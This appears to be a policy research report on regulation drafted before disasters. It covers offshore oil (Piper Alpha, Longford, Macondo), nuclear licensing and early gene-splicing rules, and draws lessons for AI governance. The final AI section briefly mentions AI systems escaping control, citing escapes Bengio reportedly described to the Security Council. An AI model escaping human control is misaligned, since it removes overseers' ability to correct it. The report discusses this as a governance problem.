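Britain's 1984 safety-case rules for chemical sites did not cover oil platforms, where crews slept close to gas at very high pressure. The government extended the safety case offshore only after fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in July 1988, killing 167 men. Similar sequences followed in the Australian state of Victoria, with the Longford accident in 1998, and in the United States, with Macondo in 2010. In each case workable rules had been written before the accident, so all three regimes count as drafted before a disaster but enacted after it. The reasons the rules had not been applied differed in each place.

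### Sea Gem and the first offshore rules

Britain hurriedly opened the North Sea to drilling in 1964, using licence terms written in 1935 for onshore wells. Paterson (2011) describes the consequences for safety in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*. Companies had to obey any safety instruction from the minister, who had little expertise to draw on and told them to follow a code written by the Institute of Petroleum. In December 1965 BP's drilling rig Sea Gem sank and 13 men died. Cullen later noted that the only penalty for ignoring safety procedures was to revoke the company's licence. That was far too drastic for most breaches, and it could not be used against the many subcontractors, who held no licence.

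Britain legislated in response to a disaster at home, the sinking of the Sea Gem, but it did so slowly. In 1967 the inquiry into the sinking called for a statutory code with credible sanctions. It also thought the industry so large and complex that generalisations could be "both inapt and dangerous", a view that fitted poorly with recommending detailed rules. Parliament passed an enabling act in 1971, and officials made eleven sets of regulations under it between 1972 and 1980. The first regulations on everyday working safety came in 1976, the year Piper Alpha began producing oil, and those on well control came last.

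By then the 1974 Act had replaced this kind of detailed rule-writing onshore with general duties. In 1977 officials extended those duties to offshore platforms but kept the detailed regulations there. They left the enforcement of both to the Department of Energy's petroleum engineering division, which also handled licences for oil exploration and production.

### The committee that kept the old regulator

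In April 1977 a well on the Bravo platform, in the Norwegian part of the North Sea, blew out and spilled oil for a week. Nobody died, but the British government appointed a committee under the safety expert J. H. Burgoyne to review its own rules. A minister told the Commons that the committee met 40 times in a year, visited 14 sites and made 62 recommendations (Hansard, 1980). The committee wanted one agency to lead on offshore safety, and most members chose the petroleum engineering division. The two trade union members, Lyons and Miller, wanted the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) instead, and warned in a note of dissent that the existing regulator and the industry might have "shared values".

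The minister, Hamish Gray, sided with the majority. On a platform, equipment that would be spread out on land sits close together, some of it at pressures above 5,000 pounds per square inch, and the crew lives on top of it. Gray said the only government experts on such equipment worked in his department, and that safety inspectors needed constant access to its specialists on oil reservoirs. There were too few of them to divide between two bodies. The Labour MP Tam Dalyell replied that the same experts could advise whichever body was in charge. Gray insisted that safety and the technical details of a field had to be considered together, and denied that a department promoting an industry had a conflict of interest in policing it.

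The government rejected only one recommendation outright, on the approval of specialist surveyors. In February 1981 it put the division in charge, with four HSE inspectors on loan, according to Hansard (1981).

The rules that went unused were those HSE had developed for chemical plants, since Burgoyne's committee did not draft a safety-case regime. Oil companies knew how to comply with them, because their onshore subsidiaries had already written safety cases for refineries and petrochemical plants, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea*. Neither Paterson nor Barrell (1992), in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, describes a campaign by the companies in 1984 to keep such rules off their platforms. The main obstacle seems to have been the split of responsibilities that ministers had confirmed three years earlier. HSE had the idea, but the division controlled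 offshore policy and had spent a decade working on a different kind of rule.

Woolfson (1993), in *Five years later, they are still in peril on the sea*, writes that the companies fiercely resisted trade union involvement and compulsory safety committees. Workers who raised safety problems risked being marked "not required back". Woolfson was a strong critic of the industry, but if this account is even roughly right, the people best placed to report a near miss had good reason to keep quiet.

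### Norway's different response to the same warning

The Bravo blowout had a larger effect on the Norwegian regulator. Havtil, Norway's offshore safety authority, explains in its history *Early years* that detailed requirements had led companies to wait for inspectors' orders instead of taking responsibility for their decisions. In 1979 the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate issued guidelines on "internal control", which made each company responsible for checking its own safety. Inspectors would supervise how the company managed safety instead of specifying its equipment. Draugen Industriminne's *Offshore safety in Norway to 1990* (2018) also links this change to the blowout, and to the extension of Norway's workplace law offshore.

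In March 1980 the *Alexander L. Kielland*, a floating hostel for oil workers, capsized and 123 people died. Havtil's *Turning point for safety work* credits the disaster with a completely new safety regime, including a Petroleum Act in force from 1985. But Havtil's *1970s when the NCS became Norwegian* stresses that much was already in place or under way by 1980. Separating guidelines from binding law, and fixed platforms from mobile units, makes the two accounts easier to reconcile. The Petroleum Directorate did not become responsible for mobile units, such as the *Kielland*, until 1985.

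Norway partly contradicts the claim that regulators change course only after people die. The Norwegian regulator changed its method after an accident that killed nobody, though a much deadlier one came before the new law. Britain had the same warning and used it to confirm its existing arrangements.

### Piper Alpha

On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha tried to start a spare pump. The day shift had replaced a safety valve in its pipework with a cover that was not leak-tight, and the night shift did not know. Gas condensate, a very flammable liquid, escaped and exploded. The explosion disabled the emergency systems, and two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil towards the fire. Within an hour and a half, large gas pipelines running through the platform had burst.

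Occidental, Piper Alpha's American operator, had received several warnings, which Cullen listed in a speech printed as *Lord Cullen Piper Alpha investigator*. In 1986 consultants warned that a fire fed by the gas pipelines would be almost impossible to fight. Nine months before the disaster, a worker died after similar failures in shift handover. A company report in 1988 predicted that the structure could begin to fail within 10 to 15 minutes of a large fire. Managers rejected undersea shut-off valves and fireproofing as impractical, and relied on equipment that the first explosion disabled. They had never assessed the platform's hazards systematically, as a safety case would have required.

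Cullen's inquiry, which reported in November 1990, also severely criticised the regulator, calling its inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use". Frank Dobson, an opposition MP, told the Commons that eight full-time field inspectors had covered 217 installations (Hansard, 1990). The energy secretary, John Wakeham, replied that the department now had 60 inspectors, twice as many as in 1980, but he was speaking two years after the disaster.

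According to Wakeham, Cullen found no evidence that the department had put production before safety, so the dissenters of 1980 had recommended the right regulator partly for a reason the inquiry did not confirm. There were too few inspectors, and they had concentrated on equipment and looked too little at how the company managed its work. A regulator can fail in this way even if nobody in it favours the industry.

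### What the disaster added to the onshore rules

Wakeham accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations on the day the report came out. HSE took over offshore safety in April 1991, Parliament passed the Offshore Safety Act in March 1992, and ministers made the safety-case regulations that November. The government planned to raise the budget of HSE's new offshore division from £13 million to £35 million in four years. Barrell, who ran the division, started with about 100 staff and had 226 a year later. His target was 400.

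The regulations kept the basic idea of the 1984 rules but made it much stricter. Above all, HSE now had to accept the safety case, not just receive it. Barrell defended this against companies that thought it went too far, arguing that it would be inconsistent to demand proof of safety and then decline to judge it. Men on a platform were also unusually exposed, because they could not walk away from a fire. Operators had to show that their management system was adequate and that they audited it, and they had to provide a refuge where the crew could survive until evacuation.

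The accident also produced a narrow technical fix. In 1989, well before Cullen reported, the government required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines leading to platforms.

Sources disagree about how willingly the industry accepted Cullen's recommendations. Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations* reports that the operators' association had itself proposed a single regulator and formal safety assessments to the inquiry. Woolfson thought Cullen was "dragging a reluctant industry by the scruff of its neck", and noted that companies soon challenged the refuges, which might cost £1.5 billion. Both accounts can be true, because after 167 deaths the companies could expect stricter regulation of some kind, and a flexible safety case was preferable to detailed rules, but they still had reason to resist its most expensive requirements.

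### Longford

Australia adopted the offshore safety case after Piper Alpha, so Esso had to write safety cases for its platforms in Bass Strait, off the coast of Victoria, but not for the onshore plant at Longford that processed the platforms' gas. The federal government could regulate offshore work directly, while workplace safety on land was mostly a matter for the states.

In 1996 a national commission published a standard for major hazard facilities with much the same parts as the European rules, including a written safety report. The standard became binding only where a state put it into law, and Victoria had not done so by September 1998. Victoria had already had a warning in 1991, when a fire at the Coode Island chemical store in Melbourne sent toxic smoke over the city but killed nobody. The state government favoured lighter regulation, which may explain part of the delay, but there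 is much less evidence of organised opposition than in the American case. Perhaps nobody in power considered the standard urgent.

On 25 September 1998 the flow of warm oil through a heat exchanger at Longford stopped, and the steel grew cold and brittle. When workers restarted the flow, the exchanger broke and released gas, which caught fire. Two men died and eight were injured. The plant supplied nearly all of Victoria's gas, and about 1.4 million households went without it for more than two weeks. Longford was a small accident by death toll, and the loss of hot water probably did more than the deaths to make it a political crisis.

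Esso blamed the workers at the plant. A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of Australian public inquiry, rejected this in 1999 because Esso had never taught them how dangerous the cold metal was. Esso had planned a hazard study (HAZOP) of that part of the plant but never carried it out. A similar loss of temperature a month before the explosion had ended without disaster, and nobody reported it through the company's incident system. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in *Lessons from Longford* (2000) that Esso was misled by its excellent record on minor injuries, which was a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

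Victoria's new regulations took effect in July 2000. Unlike the national standard, they required sites to hold a licence, which the regulator would grant only after judging the safety case. Existing sites had two years to obtain one. Victoria's general safety duties already applied to Longford before the accident but had not required an examination of the plant. In 2001 a court fined Esso A$2 million for breaching those duties.

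New South Wales did not make comparable regulations until 2008, twelve years after the standard, even though the explosion had happened in a neighbouring state and there was a tested law to copy.

### Macondo

The American delay was longer and more deliberate. The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, first asked for comments in 1991 on requiring companies to have a safety management programme. The industry responded by writing its own programme, which the American Petroleum Institute published in 1993 as a recommended practice. The agency agreed to let companies adopt it voluntarily and monitored the results. It reconsidered a binding rule in 2006 and proposed one in June 2009.

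Even then, after reviewing more than 1,400 incidents, the agency proposed to make only four elements of the industry's own document compulsory: analysing hazards, managing changes, writing operating procedures and keeping equipment sound. Companies objected that this was unnecessary. BP wrote in September 2009 that the industry's safety statistics showed the voluntary programmes were working, and that it did not support such extensive and prescriptive rules.

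Like Britain's old petroleum division, the agency leased the seabed, collected the revenue and policed safety. But this conflict of interest cannot be the whole explanation, since the agency kept coming back to the proposal. The industry's statistics also made it hard to argue that anything was wrong.

On 20 April 2010 gas from BP's Macondo well reached the rig *Deepwater Horizon*, in the Gulf of Mexico, and exploded. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the sea for nearly three months. Managers were on board that day partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to make someone miss a day's work.

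Before the blowout, the crew tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding back the oil and gas. They reduced the pressure inside the well to see whether it would rise again. It rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch, a clear sign that the seal had failed. Cullen recounts that the crew assumed from the start that the cement was good and kept testing until they found an explanation that fitted that assumption.

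The agency's successor published the final safety-management rule on 15 October 2010, less than six months after the explosion. It made all thirteen elements of the industry's document compulsory, including training, emergency response and audits, instead of the four proposed in 2009. The 2009 draft might have helped at Macondo, because BP changed its plans for closing the well several times in the final days without a proper review. But neither version contained a rule on the test the crew misread. The government put one in a separate drilling regulation, which it wrote in response to the accident and published the same week.

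The safety-management rule was still much weaker than a British safety case, since companies did not need the regulator's approval for their programmes. In 2013 the government added independent audits and a right for any worker to stop dangerous work, but it never required companies to have a safety case accepted by the regulator. Having a draft ready helped the agency move quickly, but also gave it a reason to go no further than the kind of rule it had already been considering.

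The European Union also responded to Macondo. According to Williams, its planned revision of the Seveso directive had left out offshore installations in 1992, when British officials wanted a separate directive for them. The EU enacted one in 2013 (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). An accident in American waters prompted it, although Piper Alpha had shown Europeans the same danger 25 years earlier.

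### Whether the new rules worked

The British regime has the longest record. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) looked at 13 installations whose safety cases estimated risk before and after planned improvements. The estimates implied about four deaths a year across the 13 before the improvements and 1.19 after, a fall of about 70 percent. Three old platforms accounted for most of the reduction.

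These were calculations of future risk, not counts of lives saved. HSE was evaluating its own regulations, and it acknowledged that they were probably not the only cause. Of 21 companies surveyed, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten others gave most of the credit to Cullen's report. Some firms had started work early because they knew the rules were coming, so nobody could cleanly separate the effect of the law from that of the disaster.

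The regulations had cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, near the bottom of the range HSE had forecast. HSE used its power to refuse safety cases to make companies fix problems. By March 1995 it had raised 13 problems that companies had to fix before it would accept a case, and 575 that might have led it to refuse. As a result, companies modified equipment and better protected escape routes from fire, among other changes.

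HSE has also collected reports of oil and gas leaks on platforms since October 1992. Companies reported more than 200 a year through most of the 1990s and roughly half as many by the late 2010s. The decline was uneven, with major and significant leaks rising from 61 in 2008–09 to 85 the following year. Leaks are a useful measure because Piper Alpha began with one. But no comparable count exists from before the disaster, and companies report their own leaks. British oil and gas production has also fallen by more than half since 1999, so some of the decline probably reflects a smaller industry.

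No accident on a British platform since Piper Alpha has been nearly as deadly. Excluding helicopter crashes, accidents on British installations killed ten or more people twice between 1964 and 1993, when the new regulations took effect, or about once every 14 or 15 years. None has killed that many in the 33 years since. This is encouraging, but even at the old rate, a gap that long would occur by chance about one time in ten.

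Paper compliance also returned. Between 2004 and 2007 HSE inspected about 100 installations and found that some companies could not keep track of which safety equipment was broken or overdue for maintenance. Pipes and valves were deteriorating on platforms with accepted safety cases. Paterson concludes that the approach was sound but depended on a regulator that kept looking for what companies had missed. That seems fair, since HSE's inspectors exposed the problem.

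The national commission that investigated Macondo reported that, from 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both. But those figures mostly reflect ordinary accidents, and not all European countries used safety cases. The evidence as a whole suggests that the new regimes reduced risk, but it cannot show by how much.

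HSE could also correct its rules. In 2005 it replaced the duty to resubmit each safety case every three years with a thorough review every five years, because companies found the old system bureaucratic and each round achieved less than the one before. Flexibility can also weaken a regime. Woolfson's *Safety on North Sea oil platforms* describes a confidential note, written within a few years of Cullen's report, in which an energy minister urged the operators to leave "no stone unturned" in finding rules to remove.

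### What a ready draft was worth

| | Piper Alpha | Longford | Macondo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text already available | Onshore regulations, 1984 | National standard, 1996 | Industry practice, 1993; proposed rule, June 2009 |
| Accident | July 1988 | September 1998 | April 2010 |
| New rules | November 1992 | July 2000 | October 2010 |
| Time from accident to new rules | 4 years 4 months | 21 months | 6 months |
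| Deadline for existing operations | November 1995 | June 2002 | November 2011 |
| Main addition | Regulator must accept the safety case | Licence based on the safety case | All thirteen elements instead of four |

After Flixborough, Britain had no draft rules to start from, and it took more than ten years to make its safety-case regulations and fifteen to apply them fully. Regulators moved faster after Piper Alpha, Longford and Macondo, and fastest after Macondo, when American officials had already published a proposed rule. It also helped that Britain did not have to wait for a European directive in 1992, and that Victoria and the United States could draw on other countries' experience. But the American agency probably could not have produced its rule in six months without the earlier drafts.

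All three accidents changed how strict the rules were more than what they covered. Experts had already decided that operators should study their hazards and write down how they controlled them. After the deaths, governments could require more of operators, and in Britain and Victoria they gave the regulator power to refuse approval. Most of the earlier work survived, which is encouraging for anyone drafting rules before a disaster. But a draft trimmed to satisfy industry before a disaster may be weaker than the law that could pass after one.

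Even if governments had adopted these rules shortly before the accidents, the deadlines for compliance could still have fallen afterward. If Britain had extended the 1984 rules to platforms immediately, with the same deadlines, Piper Alpha's safety case would have been due in July 1989, a year after the fire. If Victoria had adopted the national standard at the end of 1996 and allowed two years to comply, as it later did, Longford's deadline would have fallen three months after the explosion. The American rule gave companies 13 months to comply, so a final version issued as soon as comments closed in September 2009 would have taken full effect about six months after Macondo.

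Some simpler duties, such as emergency planning, could have applied sooner. But existing operators need time to write a safety case, and a regulator needs time to hire people who can judge it. If a legislature passes an AI law in December 2026 with a two-year transition, the regulator will get its first full set of safety cases at the end of 2028. If an accident happens before then, the law will have imposed only whatever interim duties the legislature included.

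## Nuclear reactors: licensing before a civil accident

American nuclear licensing is the best candidate for a major-hazard regime that did not need an accident. In 1954 Congress required private companies to get a federal licence before they built or ran a reactor. The country's first large nuclear power station started up three years later, and no accident at such a station became famous until Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, in 1979. The licensing rules bound reactor operators, unlike the workable rules that existed at the time of the Piper Alpha, Longford and Macondo accidents.

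The circumstances were unusual, though, because the government already owned every useful power reactor design, and the public knew from Hiroshima how destructive nuclear energy could be.

### Safety review inside a government monopoly

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave it a monopoly over nuclear fuel and the plants that made or used it. Congress was mainly concerned with bombs and secrecy. Private companies could not own reactors, so the AEC had nobody to license and had to regulate itself.

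In June 1947 the US Atomic Energy Commission set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee of outside experts, which the physicist Edward Teller chaired for six years. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) quotes Teller's recollection that impatient friends called the committee the "Committee for Reactor Prevention". Engineers had made cars and aeroplanes safer by trial and error, but Teller thought an error with a reactor could endanger a whole city, so "the trials had to be on paper". Bostrom later made the same argument about existential risks.

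The committee asked the designers of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and to include equipment that would prevent it. Members then tried to think of a worse accident. If they found a plausible one, they judged the designers' analysis inadequate. The first engineer on the committee objected that safeguards should rest on experience instead of theory, and resigned after one meeting, citing other duties.

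By 1951 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) required a written hazards report on each new reactor, usually before it decided whether to build on the proposed site. The designers had to list the known hazards, explain their calculations and assumptions, and estimate how much radioactive material would escape if their precautions failed. These reports contained most of the elements of a safety case, 14 years before Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the idea. But the AEC's safety committee could only advise, and the commissioners decided how to weigh safety against the rest of their programme.

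### Setting limits without accident data

McCullough, Mills and Teller wrote in *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, a paper for a 1955 United Nations conference, that the committee could not work as an insurer would because there were no useful statistics. No reactor accident had yet had serious consequences. They called it exceedingly lucky that a runaway reactor had not killed anyone, and warned against counting on more luck.

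Designers could work out some of the safeguards a reactor needed from physics, without seeing one run away. In a chain reaction, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and in a large reactor of the time a generation lasted about a thousandth of a second. If a fault makes each generation 1 percent larger than the one before, the power grows by a factor of about 2.7 every tenth of a second (0.001 ÷ 0.01), and by about 1,000 in 0.7 seconds. That is too fast for an operator to stop, so the reactor needed an automatic shutdown system and limits on how quickly anyone could withdraw the control rods.

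They could also calculate how much radioactivity a reactor contained. A day after shutdown, a reactor with a thermal power of 250 megawatts would still hold as much as about 300 tons of radium. McCullough and colleagues compared running such a reactor to "both explosive and virulent poison production under the same roof".

The committee's first way of protecting the public was distance. By 1948 it had a rule of thumb, usually cited from its report of 1950, for the area around a reactor that the operator had to control:

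R = 0.01 × √P

R is the radius in miles and P is the reactor's thermal power in kilowatts. The committee assumed that half of the radioactive fission products would escape in a cloud, with no building to contain them. After allowing for the weather and the time needed to evacuate, it set the radius so that a person at the edge would receive 300 roentgens, a dose that causes severe illness and can kill.

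For a small reactor of 10,000 kilowatts, the square root is 100 and the radius is one mile. A modern power station that produces 1,000 megawatts of electricity needs about 3,000 megawatts of heat, or 3 million kilowatts. The square root is then about 1,732, so the radius is about 17 miles and the area more than 900 square miles. The government had enough empty land for this in Idaho and at Hanford, in Washington State. Electricity companies did not, and they wanted to build near cities because long transmission lines were expensive.

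Engineers got around the problem by putting the reactor inside a strong, nearly airtight building. General Electric did this first with a submarine reactor at West Milton, New York, within 30 miles of Albany. The designers of a research reactor near Chicago and of the Shippingport power station in Pennsylvania did the same, and containment soon became standard for American power reactors. Indian Point, 24 miles from New York City, had two layers of containment.

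Nobody had a formula for how much distance from populated areas a steel shell could replace, so the AEC judged each site separately. In 1958 the committee considered a small reactor near Elk River, Minnesota. The applicant estimated that if the core melted, a person who stayed at the site boundary for eight hours could receive 4,800 rems to the thyroid. The AEC's staff thought this dose much too high to accept as a standard. The committee still approved the site, on condition that the building met its leakage limit and the operator acquired more land. It admitted that it was relaxing its earlier practice.

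The history of the 17-mile rule is fairly good evidence that a regulator can loosen a first threshold that proves too strict. The rule did not stop the industry from growing, because engineers found another way to provide the protection. But the AEC loosened it under commercial pressure, and before any serious accident had tested a containment building.

### Letting companies in

*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) traces the 1954 Act mostly to the Cold War. In 1953, AEC commissioner Thomas Murray warned of a "nuclear power race" and feared that energy-poor countries would turn to the Soviet Union if it won. Congress ended the government's monopoly and told the AEC both to encourage a private nuclear industry and to protect the public from its hazards.

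Under the Act, a company needed a permit to build a reactor and then a licence to run it. The AEC would grant the permit if it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant could operate safely on that site, even if some safety questions were still open. Designs were changing too quickly for fixed standards, and the two steps allowed the AEC to approve construction before it knew all the details. The disadvantage was that the company had already spent most of the money by the second decision. Bengio's proposal to license the training of an AI system and then its release would have the same advantage and disadvantage.

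Licensing faced its first serious test in 1956, when a group of companies led by Detroit Edison wanted to build a fast breeder, an advanced type of reactor, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The safeguards committee reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the AEC was still considering the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners granted a conditional permit by three votes to one, and refused to show the committee's report to the governor of Michigan. In 1966, three years after the reactor first ran, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

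Strauss and the other commissioners cared about safety and knew that an accident could ruin the industry, but Congress was pressing them to show results. Commissioner Willard Libby said the "great hazard" was that unnecessary regulation would kill nuclear power at birth.

### Pricing an accident that had not happened

Companies also worried about paying for an accident. Private insurers offered about $60 million of cover for each plant, four times the most they had offered any other industry. They had no accident records either, so they set high premiums and promised to return much of the money after ten years if losses stayed small. General Electric still thought the cover was too low, and told Congress in 1957 that without government help it would stop work on the Dresden power station near Chicago.

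To find out how much help might be needed, the AEC had asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to estimate the damage from a major accident. WASH-740, published in March 1957, assumed a reactor producing 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity, about 30 miles from a large city, which had run for 180 days and built up nearly its full stock of fission products. In the worst case, half of these escaped into the air. The report estimated that, depending mainly on the weather, the accident would kill between zero and 3,400 people, injure up to 43,000, and cause between $500,000 and $7 billion of property damage.

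The laboratory had much more trouble estimating the odds of a major release. Some experts refused to give a figure, and those who did put the chance at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. With 100 reactors running, that would mean an average of one such accident every 1,000 to 10 million years. The report acknowledged that these numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact".

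In August 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government would cover up to $500 million of damage beyond the private insurance. Senator Clinton Anderson had chosen this limit rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry unlimited cover. Private insurance and government cover together came to about 8 percent of the worst property damage estimated in WASH-740. WASH-740 is a precedent for Carpenter's hope that a modelled loss could help persuade legislators to act on AI, although it led them mainly to reassure investors.

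Senator Anderson, still angry about the Detroit reactor, also used the bill to tighten licensing. His amendments gave the safeguards committee a permanent legal role, made its reports on reactors public, and required a public hearing on every application. The AEC disliked all three but accepted them because it wanted the insurance. Congress strengthened the safety regime without an accident by attaching the new duties to insurance the industry badly needed.

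The law did not make the AEC more willing to publish bad news. In the mid-1960s Brookhaven updated its study for a much larger reactor and estimated that an accident could kill as many as 45,000 people, but the AEC did not release that work until 1973.

### Whether the case really counts

By August 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission could demand evidence of safety from a private company and refuse it a licence. Whether this regulation came before nuclear energy's defining disaster depends on whether the atomic bomb counts as that disaster.

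Hiroshima and Nagasaki were attacks with weapons, and a power reactor cannot explode like a bomb, so strictly speaking they were not accidents of the activity that Congress was regulating. American licensing therefore meets the definition. But after the bombings, nobody needed to persuade legislators that radiation was deadly, so the case provides little evidence about whether lawmakers will act on a danger that most voters think is imaginary.

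The early reactor accidents are a weaker objection to the claim that nuclear regulation came before a defining disaster. In December 1952, operators' mistakes and faulty control rods caused fuel to melt in a research reactor at Chalk River, Canada, and about a million gallons of radioactive water collected in the basement. Nobody died, and few people outside the field remember it. The accident was a warning, but the US Atomic Energy Commission had set up its safeguards committee five years earlier.

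State ownership is a stronger reason for doubt. Before 1954 private companies could not own reactors, so the licensing law loosened a ban. Because it opened a new business to companies and took away nothing they already had, they had little reason to mount the kind of opposition Wilson described.

The AEC's conflict of interest weakened the licensing regime but did not disqualify it, because the AEC always had the legal power to refuse a license. Britain's petroleum division and the American offshore agency had the same conflict, and governments moved safety regulation elsewhere only after deadly accidents. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and created a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) without such an accident. It did so after years of public criticism and an oil crisis that made President Nixon want faster licensing.

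Britain followed the more common pattern of legislating after a disaster at home. In October 1957 a reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire while making plutonium for bombs. The fire spread radioactive iodine over nearby farmland, and officials had milk from about 200 square miles poured away. Parliament passed a licensing act in 1959. Work on the first commercial nuclear stations had begun in 1957 without such licences.

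It is less clear that the Windscale fire caused the 1959 act, because Britain needed some rules on insurance once bodies other than its Atomic Energy Authority owned reactors. The act even exempted the Authority, which ran Windscale. British and American officials understood the hazard about equally well. The main difference was probably that the United States was handing reactors to private companies, while in Britain public bodies built the reactors and ministers could assume that they already controlled them.

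### Three Mile Island as a test of rules made in advance

By the late 1960s, experts at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) no longer trusted containment completely. Between 1963 and 1969, the AEC issued 38 construction permits for reactors bigger than Oyster Creek, in New Jersey, before Oyster Creek had started running. A larger core produces more heat after shutdown, and in 1967 a task force concluded that if the emergency cooling failed, a melted core could break through the containment building. Safety now depended on the cooling system, but in small-scale tests simulating a pipe break in 1970 and 1971, about 90 percent of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

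The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, then held hearings that lasted 135 days and slightly revised its rules. Both the tests and the rules focused on a sudden break in a large pipe. A study led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found in 1975 that small leaks and operator errors also contributed heavily to the risk, but the finding had little effect on how companies trained their staff.

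On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at Three Mile Island stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control panel did not make this clear. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced it to a trickle. About half of the core melted.

The containment building held. Fewer than 20 of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor escaped. Walker and Wellock, historians at the NRC, report that studies over two decades found no increase in cancer that could be attributed to the accident. The NRC has an interest in that conclusion, but the two historians often criticize the regulators. Under the formula of the 1940s, a reactor of this size would have needed an exclusion radius of nearly 17 miles. Harrisburg, the state capital, was only about ten miles away, so the accident severely tested the decision to rely on containment instead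 of distance.

Training and information sharing failed badly. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. Engineers at the company that supplied both reactors urged it to send operators clearer instructions, but none arrived before the accident at Three Mile Island.

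This is the best evidence so far against the objection that nobody can write good rules for an accident that has not happened. The AEC had prepared for the wrong kind of leak, which fits the objection. But the containment building still greatly reduced the harm, because it works in much the same way whether a leak starts in a large pipe or a small valve. Protections that do not depend on guessing the cause of an accident seem to be the safest to require in advance.

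After the accident the NRC set stricter requirements for training, testing and licensing operators, and promoted simulators and better control rooms. It stationed at least two inspectors at every plant and created an office to study reports of malfunctions. About 144,000 people had left the area in some confusion, so companies also had to plan how to evacuate everyone within ten miles, which required the cooperation of state governments. New York refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, which was finished but never operated commercially.

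The companies formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share lessons. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how the institute once forced out a company's senior executives by telling the board and the NRC about warnings the executives had ignored. This self-regulation worked partly because the NRC could step in if it failed.

### Which of these conditions AI shares

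American officials in the 1950s feared losing the nuclear race to the Soviet Union, much as their successors fear losing the AI race to China. They still created a licensing system by law, but the race made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) reluctant to refuse anyone a license.

Ownership is the most important difference between nuclear power and AI. The 1954 Act let private companies own reactors, which they could not do before. AI companies already sell their models to hundreds of millions of people, so a licensing law would restrict something they are now free to do. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, which covers 43 works, lists the dominance of private industry among the main limits of the comparison, along with the speed of AI development and the lack of any agreement on its risks like the one that followed Hiroshima.

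Some researchers in the review propose regaining control through computer chips, whose role in AI is somewhat like uranium's in nuclear power. The comparison is imperfect, because chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect and a thief can copy a finished model. A government could still require a licence for access to the largest data centres, but it would be imposing this on companies that already have access.

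AI regulators also lack an equivalent of reactor physics. They could already copy Teller's procedure by asking a developer to describe the worst accident its model could cause and then trying to think of a worse one. But nobody can calculate how quickly an AI system would escape control, as engineers could for a chain reaction, or use the system's size to set a safe distance. The lack of reliable odds is less of an obstacle, since the AEC licensed reactors on engineering judgment even though experts' estimates of the odds in 1957 differed by a factor of 10,000.

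The escapes that Bengio described to the Security Council show that AI also has nothing as dependable as a containment building. The AEC could draw on government laboratories that had designed reactors, while much of the expertise in frontier AI is inside the companies that a regulator would have to judge.

The lesson of Davis-Besse is much easier to apply. The review describes a proposal that AI developers decide in advance which events count as reportable incidents, so that other companies and the regulator learn of near misses. A government can require this without owning the technology or knowing how to judge a safety case.

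Liability could give legislators the kind of leverage Anderson had. Trout proposes making frontier developers pay for catastrophic accidents regardless of fault, up to a fixed limit, and requiring them to carry insurance. Trout expects the insurers to inspect developers and fund safety research, as nuclear insurers have done, but does not regard this as a substitute for regulation. If AI companies came to fear unlimited claims, they would value a limit on liability, and Congress could ask for binding safety duties in return, as it did in 1957.

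## Gene splicing, carbon storage and borrowed chemical rules

Gene splicing is a harder test of whether governments act early than nuclear energy, because its dangers were entirely hypothetical in the 1970s, while Congress already knew in 1954 that nuclear energy could kill. The technique, which scientists call recombinant DNA, joins DNA from different organisms, usually by inserting a gene into a bacterium that then copies it. It had injured nobody when Britain made its rules binding in 1978. The United States had written rules in 1976, but they bound only laboratories that took government money.

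### A pause that scientists asked for

In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg joined DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. A colleague worried that the combined DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that biologists grow in the laboratory and that also lives in the human gut. Berg had not meant to put it there, but he stopped because he could not be certain that his staff were safe, according to the US National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. By the summer of 1973 other researchers had given *E. coli* a working antibiotic-resistance gene. Scientists at that year's Gordon Conference, a regular research meeting, asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks.

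The academy turned to Berg. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The request had no legal force, but laboratories observed it.

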